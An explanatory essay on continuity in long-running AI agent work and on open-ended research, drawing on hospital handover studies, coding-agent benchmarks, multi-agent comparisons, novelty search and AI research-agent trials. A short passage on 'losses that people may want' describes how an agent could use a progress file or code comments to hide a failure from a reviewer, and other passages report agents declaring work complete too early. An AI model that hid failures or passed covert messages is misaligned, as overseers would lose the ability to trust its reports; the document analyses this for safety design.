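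Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, so something else might have improved care in those years. But harm that better handovers couldn't have prevented hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100, which counts against that explanation. The programme also included workshops, observation with feedback and new forms, so we can't tell from the study what effect the five headings had by themselves.

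Later results are mixed. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a follow-up in 32 hospitals from 2015 to 2017 that relied on trainees' own reports of harm. *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* reports that adverse events fell by 47%. In a randomized trial, *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, a similar programme led doctors to hand over more patients and order more tests overnight, but it didn't significantly change errors or patients' outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found better handovers 18 months later but no significant change in readmissions or complications. A structured routine reliably improves what doctors pass on, but whether patients benefit probably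 depends on how much harm bad handovers were causing before.

AI agents lose more than doctors do. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long project has to run over several sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes a post by Anthropic engineers, who wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that the agents left features unfinished, repeated work or declared the project complete too soon. Agents also can't carry out the last step of I-PASS, because the previous session has ended and can't answer questions.

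Losing context can help, though. Hall splits a run when an agent starts treating its own earlier guesses as facts, and gives the new session only verified facts. He adds that handing over a small edit can take more work than making it. Anthropic's engineers once cleared Claude Sonnet 4.5's context partway through tasks because the model tended to finish early as it neared its context limit, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Anthropic now cites the resets as an example of how design assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

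### Parts that pass their tests but fit badly

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 coding agents on 36 problems, each a series of three to eight tasks. In every task, the agent extends its own program in a new session that keeps only the files. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python code. The second task adds support for two more programming languages, and the fifth adds another three. An agent that builds the tool around Python can pass the first task's tests but then has to rewrite much of the tool twice.

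Orlanski and colleagues measured how far a program's complexity piles up in functions that are already complex. They gave each function *f* a weight,

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where *CC* counts the independent routes through the function. "Erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten routes. A program with one 100-line function of 16 routes (mass 160) and four 25-line functions of four routes (mass 20 each) has an erosion of 160/240, or 67%.

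Erosion rose in 77% of runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight tasks. Between the first task and the last, the agents' pass rate on core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Their pass rate on tests of detailed behaviour fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%, so anyone watching just that figure would have missed most of the decay. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best agent passed every test, including those from earlier tasks, on only 14.8% of the 196 tasks.

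Code written by people decays too. Erosion rose over the history of 53% of 473 public projects, though their average erosion was half that of the agents' code. The comparison of how fast the two decay is rough, since a step in a project's history isn't the same size as a task in the benchmark. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with better code, but on average it decayed no more slowly. With that instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but so did the share of tasks on which it passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

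Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, examined how unnoticed mistakes affect later work. They drew 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of real Python projects. An agent handled each request in a new session, starting from the code the last session left, and never learned whether that code had passed the hidden tests. On average, ten models completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains.

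Much of that drop is ordinary arithmetic. A worker with a 5% chance of failing at each of 20 independent steps gets through all of them $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time. The agents did better than that because a chain counted as complete if every test passed at the end, so they could repair earlier mistakes. Only 39% of chains had no failure along the way. The more telling result is how success on the next request depends on the number of earlier requests that are still failing:

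| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

The requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, which explains part of the decline. But when agents started the same requests from the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke something that had worked while handling a later request, usually something it had built itself.

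When every earlier request had passed its tests, Cuadron and Gupta's agents did almost as well on agent-written code as on human-written code, with an average gap of one percentage point. This result and the seemingly contradictory one from Orlanski and colleagues are both consistent with passing tests protecting the next few tasks while poor structure makes later ones harder. Orlanski and colleagues' agents started from an empty folder and had to choose the program's structure. Cuadron and Gupta's agents extended projects that people had already designed, and the study measured whether the next request succeeded, not how tidy the code was.

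### One agent or several

Workers can also make parts separately at the same time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six kinds of task. Every design used the same tools, prompts and total number of steps. The table gives the range of results for the four teams, relative to the single agent's average score.

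| Type of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office software | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing reported software faults | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial questions suit a team because several agents can follow different sources at once, and the best team answered 63% correctly, compared with 35% for the single agent. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone and crafted the wall in three steps. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and spent much of its budget on messages. The models date from 2025, and the software and command-line results are based on 20 tasks for each setup.

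Other comparisons often give a team more computing power than the single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies to correct for this. In 53 of 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent, the lead disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts and vote. The teams trailed these stronger baselines by 4.2 percentage points on average. The paper also proves that if all the agents have the same evidence, discussion can't add information about the answer, though it may still help them use what they have. Nine studies are a small sample, and most of them test questions with short answers, so they provide little evidence about projects that last for weeks.

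Newer results mostly show teams saving time. In *RoboTeam* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol completed 27 to 29 tasks with many robot arms whether it worked alone or in one of three kinds of team, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a team cut the median time on long tasks from 162 to 110 minutes and completed more of them, but it took longer on tasks made up mostly of consecutive steps.

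A single agent isn't always best for work whose steps depend on each other. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a planner working with a second agent beat a single agent by 6.8 points on one business system, mainly on harder tasks that chained several steps, but did slightly worse on another system. The paper attributes the gain to weaknesses in the underlying model's reasoning. *WybeCoder* (2026), which tests writing code together with proofs that it works, found that splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but hurt Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A company that changes models should therefore test again whether splitting the work helps.

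### Costs that arrive after the episode

A worker who has all the context and makes parts that fit can still do the wrong thing because the episode ends too soon. Suppose a machine needs upkeep that costs 10 a month, and skipping it creates a 20% chance of a breakdown the next month, which costs 100. Skipping the upkeep then costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, twice as much as doing it.

If a new worker takes over every month and the company judges each one by that month's costs, skipping maintenance saves 10 and does no visible harm that month. Any breakdown happens in the next worker's month, when it is too late to prevent. Every worker makes the choice that looks best for their own month, and the company loses an average of 10 a month.

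Longer episodes reduce the loss but don't remove it. A worker on a three-month contract will do the upkeep for the first two months, because the breakdowns it prevents would happen before the contract ends, and skip it in the third.

| Length of contract | Months with upkeep | Average cost left to the next worker | Average waste per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 20 | 120 |
| 3 months | First 2 | 20 | 40 |
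| 12 months | First 11 | 20 | 10 |

A worker with a monthly target can neglect upkeep without being selfish. Measurable targets crowd out other work, and the upkeep has no benefit within the month the target covers. An AI agent is in the same position if its developer rewards it only for completing the current task.

There is little direct evidence that AI agents make this mistake. Orlanski and colleagues found that the average cost of a task in their benchmark grew 2.2 times between the first task and the last, as it would if upkeep were neglected. But the programs also grew, and the later requirements may have been harder, so neglected upkeep can explain only part of the increase. Prompts that asked for cleaner code raised the cost of each task by 12% on average but didn't slow the code's decay, so it isn't clear that the extra money was well spent.

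The company could charge each worker 20 for skipping the upkeep, so that skipping no longer pays. MONA's overseer does something similar when it scores an action by its expected future effect. The difficulty is knowing that the monthly chance of a breakdown is 20%. If workers skip the upkeep for three months, the chance that nothing breaks is $0.8^3$, or 51%, and a manager who reviews that quarter may conclude that the upkeep was unnecessary.

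### What the remedies bring back

Each of the usual remedies works by letting something last longer than an episode.

| Remedy | Loss it mainly reduces | What lasts between episodes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress file | Context | One worker's notes | The notes go out of date |
| Shared memory | Context | A store that several workers read and change | One worker's mistake spreads to the rest |
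| Integration task | Coherence | The combined work and a standard for it | It comes after workers have built the parts |
| Review across episodes | Coherence and tradeoffs | A record of many runs | The reviewer overlooks the same faults as the workers |
| A person who owns the whole | All three | The person's knowledge and aims | The person is too busy, or leaves |

Anthropic addressed this problem in its coding agents by having the first session set up a list of features to build, a history of code changes and a progress file. Each later session builds a little and leaves the code in working order for the next, as ZenML describes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* is more general. It gives Claude a folder of files that it can create, read, change and delete across conversations, so it can look up a note when it needs one instead of carrying everything in its limited context.

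Software can also keep the record. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a factory's parts in stock, which is a standing goal. One order may involve waiting two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for delivery. The software records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record, so it doesn't have to restart the whole purchase. But the record can go out of date, as hospital handover sheets do, because things change after it is written. If a supplier quotes a price on Monday and raises it on Thursday, the record still shows Monday's price.

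To keep the work coherent, Hall recommends reviewing the combined result as well as each part, and limiting how many agents can change the code at once. Giving each agent its own copy of the files prevents them from overwriting each other's work, but the agents still share a design and perhaps a database. He also keeps a register of every active task, with its owner, what it may change and the next decision, which helps him see when two agents are about to build the same thing.

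A second AI model is a poor substitute for a real check. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, the seven lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while the three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. An outside message worked better, even though it told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. Sending the message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help. However, the extra repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points.

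Workers who are each responsible for one month have no reason to pay for a machine's upkeep, but someone who owns the whole job can decide that it is worth paying for. The owner can make upkeep a separate task that starts on the first of each month, and judge the worker by whether the machine has been serviced. The workers then don't need a longer view, and nobody has to remember when service is due.

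### Losses that people may want

Some forgetting is useful for safety, because a worker that remembers nothing can't carry a private plan from one run to the next. The shortsightedness that makes the monthly worker skip the upkeep also makes it less likely to scheme, in line with Drexler's safety argument. MONA accepts a similar loss of long-range planning by design.

Every remedy in the table restores some of the continuity an agent would need to carry out a long plan. A progress file that records which repair failed could also contain an instruction to hide that failure from the reviewer. Deleting the official memory wouldn't prevent this, because an agent can leave messages in anything that lasts, including code comments.

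People can choose what persists between episodes. A timer that starts the monthly service, a set of tests that reruns after each change and a log that ordinary software writes all last for years without having aims. A form with fixed fields, like the I-PASS headings, leaves less room for a hidden message than a blank page, and a person can read it faster. Memory that an AI model writes freely for its own later use is riskier, particularly if nobody reads it.

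Splitting ongoing work into episodes works when people know in advance what the next worker will need and which upkeep matters. A machine's owner can write a maintenance schedule because breakdowns have happened before. When nobody can predict which detail will matter, a handoff record with fixed fields will leave it out, and it will be lost unless the worker can decide what to remember.

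## Research without stated objectives

Nobody can schedule scientific discoveries the way they schedule maintenance, because no field has a list of the discoveries it hasn't made yet. Drexler expects research to proceed as many bounded tasks, but someone still has to choose them. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that the obvious method, picking tasks that seem to lead towards the goal, often fails when the goal is ambitious.

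### Stepping stones

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates the problem with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that holds a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, and the way out begins with pushing them together. Scoring each movement by how far apart it leaves the fingers would therefore rule out the one that works. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when improving the score leads away from the solution. They call the intermediate steps that do lead to the goal stepping stones, and these may look nothing like the goal.

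The history of computing fits this description. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephone equipment, and the first electronic computers of the 1940s used thousands of them. Someone in 1910 who wanted a better calculating machine would probably have funded work on gears rather than vacuum tubes.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that, in general, the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its measure of progress is for deciding which way to go. The claim doesn't cover every goal. Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives improving a golf swing as an example of something people can safely set out to do.

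### Breeding pictures

The idea grew out of Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images much as farmers breed animals. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe the process in *Picbreeder*. A visitor picks the images they like from a set, and the software produces a new set of slightly altered descendants. After as many rounds as they want, the visitor publishes the result. Another visitor can then branch from it, starting from the published image instead of from scratch.

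Branching, in which one person continues another's work, matters because someone breeding images alone usually gets tired and gives up after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything striking appears. Picbreeder's users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations, an average of about 20 per image, so its more elaborate images generally depended on branching.

Stanley's own experience on the site convinced him. According to the trade magazine JPT, he was breeding variations on an alien's face when the round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels. He followed that change and ended up with a sports car. If he had set out to breed a car, he would have had no reason to choose the alien. The Santa Fe Institute's *Evolution of digital images offers insights into creativity and inspiration* (2015) credits the site with the idea that set goals shouldn't drive creative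 work.

Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ask whether setting an objective has hidden drawbacks. Stanley has since reported that software given one of Picbreeder's images as a target can't breed it again. This is good evidence that how people reached the images mattered, though a poor measure of resemblance to the target could explain some of the failures.

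Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that most visitors to Picbreeder showed little interest in breeding anything, and that the results did not match the work of expert artists. The site had no overall objective, but human judgement guided every generation, because a user chose the parents and knew what they liked.

### Searching for difference

Novelty search replaces the person with a measure of difference. Lehman and Stanley tested it on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. It works as follows:

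1. The program creates a population of simple networks, 250 in the main experiment.
2. Each network steers a robot for a fixed time, and the program records what the robot did. In a maze, it records only where the robot stopped.
3. The program scores each robot by how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours seen so far.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the behaviour goes into a permanent archive.
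5. The highest-scoring networks become parents of the next generation, with small random changes that can make the networks larger.
6. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal. If one has, the search stops, and otherwise it returns to step 2.

The score in step 3 is the average distance to the *k* nearest neighbours, counting both the current population and the archive:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

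Here *x* is the new behaviour and $\mu_i$ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour. In the maze, the distance is the square of the gap between two stopping points. If *k* is 3, a robot that stops 10, 20 and 20 units from its nearest neighbours scores (100 + 400 + 400)/3 = 300. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The first robot to get stuck in that corner scored well, but once many robots have stopped there, only robots that go somewhere else score well.

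The goal does not affect which networks breed, and the program uses it only to determine when to stop. Each robot's run is a short episode, but the archive lasts from one generation to the next, and the search would have no endpoint without the check in step 6. Lehman and Stanley note that the search could continue long after a robot had reached the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places.

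### The deceptive maze

The comparison method used the same software but scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. The hard maze has dead ends that run towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores better than a robot that has started along the real route, which at first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose parents at random, as a check. Each search could test up to 250,000 networks.

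| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by goal-directed search | Solved with random parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, scoring by closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but the goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials, averaging 56,334 compared with 18,274.

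A second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, gave novelty search a smaller advantage. Networks selected for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for networks selected for distance. Robots learning to walk mostly fall over, and scoring by distance favours the ones that fall furthest forwards. Novelty search soon exhausts the different ways of falling, after which only other behaviours, such as walking, count as new.

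### Someone chose what counts as different

The maze result depends on recording where each robot stopped. If the researchers had recorded average speed or number of turns instead, novelty search would have bred robots with unusual speeds or turning habits, many of which would never have left the start.

When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid of only 16 squares and ignored differences within a square, novelty search took about three times as long but still nearly always succeeded. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and a robot halfway along the real route can be equally far from the goal, so useful progress along the route did not count as new. The measure of difference can be rough, but it has to separate the steps that matter from those that don't, so whoever chooses it needs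 some idea of which steps matter.

The results without the outer walls do more to undermine any comparison with research. Once robots could leave the maze, they could earn a high score by crossing empty ground in a direction no earlier robot had taken. They could do this in endless ways without learning anything about the maze. Scientific research is similarly unbounded. A chemist could mix thousands of pairs of chemicals that nobody has mixed before and publish a new result each time without learning anything useful. Working scientists avoid this because they have a sense of which novelties are interesting, and that sense partly serves as an objective.

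Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then pursuing a goal to refine it. They don't claim that novelty search is better than pursuing a goal, and they doubt that novelty alone would work on problems such as sorting images into categories, where there are too many possible behaviours.

### The accidents that people remember

The argument from history is weaker than the maze experiment. Lehman and Stanley counted every failed run, but histories of science seldom count the failures of scientists who had no stated goal. Suppose 1,000 scientists follow their curiosity and 1% of them make a great discovery, while 50 pursue a stated goal and 10% of them succeed. A book about these discoveries would describe ten made by following curiosity and five made by pursuing a goal. Readers would conclude that following curiosity works better, although a scientist with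 a goal was ten times as likely to succeed.

The best-known accidental discoveries also needed much deliberate work afterwards. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould had killed bacteria on one of his dishes, but he couldn't turn it into a usable drug. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified enough penicillin to treat patients in 1941. A funder could have assigned much of the Oxford work as a task, but not Fleming's observation.

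Some very ambitious projects have also met their goals on schedule. In May 1961, before any American had orbited the Earth, President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years, and finished in 13. It aimed to read 95% of the regions that contain genes, with at most one error in 10,000 letters, and by the end it had covered about 99% of them. Other scientists closed the last gaps in the genome almost 20 years later.

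A defender of the stepping-stone theory can reply that in both cases the hard discoveries had already been made. Rockets had reached orbit by 1961, and chemists could read short stretches of DNA by 1990, so the remaining work was enormous but mostly engineering. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any goal people reach can be called close and any goal they miss can be called too distant.

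A fair test would have to judge in advance how far away a goal is, and people can sometimes do that. When the United States was preparing its campaign against cancer in the early 1970s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He thought the basic biology was missing, and he turned out to be largely right. So it makes sense to ask which of the pieces needed for a research goal already exist. If nearly all of them do, a plan with dates is reasonable.

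### Paying for people or for projects

Project grants pay for work the scientist has described in advance, while some funders choose a person and let them decide what to study. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared these two kinds of funding among American biologists in *Incentives and Creativity*.

Scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, could change direction freely. Their appointments lasted five years, and HHMI tolerated early failure when deciding whether to renew them. Scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, had shorter review cycles and had to deliver results they had specified beforehand. Their grants were unlikely to be renewed if the project failed.

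Because HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records, giving more weight to the closest matches, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI scientists published highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also moved into new topics more often and published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. An increase in both very successful and unsuccessful papers is what one would expect if the funding led people to take risks.

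The study isn't conclusive, because HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show, and an HHMI appointment brings money and prestige as well as freedom. Citations are also only a proxy for scientific value. Still, the result is consistent with Azoulay's comment to MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

An HHMI appointment is still bounded in two of Drexler's three ways, because it has an end date and a budget, but it has no stated result. It is therefore less like a service than a five-year period of exploration, after which reviewers decide whether to renew it. They can be lenient about the first few years only because they can recognise good work that nobody asked for.

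### AI systems that explore but keep a checker

Several recent AI systems search widely, as novelty search does, but use a score to decide what to keep. The examples in the table come from a survey in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

| System | What it changes | What scores the result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Algorithms and other code | Programs that test each candidate automatically |
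| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of AI coding agents, which modify themselves | Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot |
| Autoresearch (2026) | The code that trains a small language model | The model's error, or the efficiency of training |
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026) | Methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision | The trained model's performance |
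| AIDE² (2026) | The tools and instructions of an automated experimenter | Separate benchmarks |

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version and builds on the successful ones. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969. Nobody told the system what the new method should look like. But people chose the problem, and a computer can check whether a proposed method gives the right answer and count its multiplications.

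The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to Picbreeder because it keeps a branching archive of agents, so a new agent can descend from one that isn't the current best. The paper reports that its agents went from solving 20% of SWE-bench problems to solving 50%. The archive lets the search back out of a dead end, but benchmarks still set the direction, and some of SWE-bench's tests reject good code or accept bad code. The agents also can't decide to pursue something else, because parts of the search procedure are fixed.

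These systems show that a machine can explore without being given a route, provided it can recognise a better result, but none of them chose its own measure of success. Even the Erdős run began with conjectures that a mathematician had already stated, and a program could check the proofs.

When there is no automatic score, some developers have used conference reviewers. In 2025, three papers written by the AI Scientist-v2 went to a workshop whose reviewers didn't know which papers a machine had written, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The organisers and developers had agreed beforehand to withdraw it. This is a rather weak test because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions and reviewers often disagree. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about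 half the accepted papers.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a stricter judge, so they gave an AI agent the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, and had the original authors grade its work. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

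The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computing and extra money for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. It read the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

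The agent struggled to decide what to pursue. For the persona question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when one method gave some encouraging early results. For the detector, it tried six approaches on small or artificial data, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of that kind could exist, though it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

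An AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agent responded by adding caveats and weakening its claims, until each paper accurately reported very limited findings. It never started over with a new approach, although it had spent less than half of its $3,000 budget on each question.

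The agent resembled a robot in one of the maze's dead ends. Each revision answered a criticism, and starting again would have made the paper worse for a day or two. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some describe it as a lack of creativity, and others say the agent settled on an idea too early. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed.

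GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, showed most of the same faults when given the detector question. It found better data but used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and did little testing of the one it chose.

The study tested only two questions, and its graders had already settled on their own approach and knew that a machine had written the papers. The original authors had spent months on work that the agent had six days to do. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They plan to test stronger models, which may do better. The gap between the agent's engineering and its judgement is still striking, because it had plenty of money and time left when its judgement failed.

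### Who sets the priorities

OpenAI reported a similar division of work between people and AI inside the company in September 2026. It said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

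OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. But a word count could miss much of the agents' influence on priorities, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code may take 10,000 lines. The statement about people comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't easily check it.

For now, the research tasks that suit a bounded service are those where someone has already chosen the question and can recognise an answer, such as repeating a published experiment, testing a compound, searching for a proof of a stated conjecture or speeding up a piece of code. Exploration can also have limits on time and money, as HHMI's appointments do, if the funder does not demand a particular result. An AI agent could work under similar terms, spending a week on an open question and delivering a record of everything it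 tried, with no obligation to produce a finding. A well-kept record would also preserve some of the failed attempts that histories leave out.

Choosing the question is harder to hand over. A funding body can give a panel until Friday to pick ten projects, but nobody can test on Friday whether the panel chose well. Nor can anyone immediately test a decision to follow up an unexpected result or abandon a line of work. A service could propose 100 directions overnight and, like Picbreeder, leave the choice to people. But people might not keep up. Picbreeder's users tired after 10 or 20 rounds, and OpenAI's agents were already doing about three days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.
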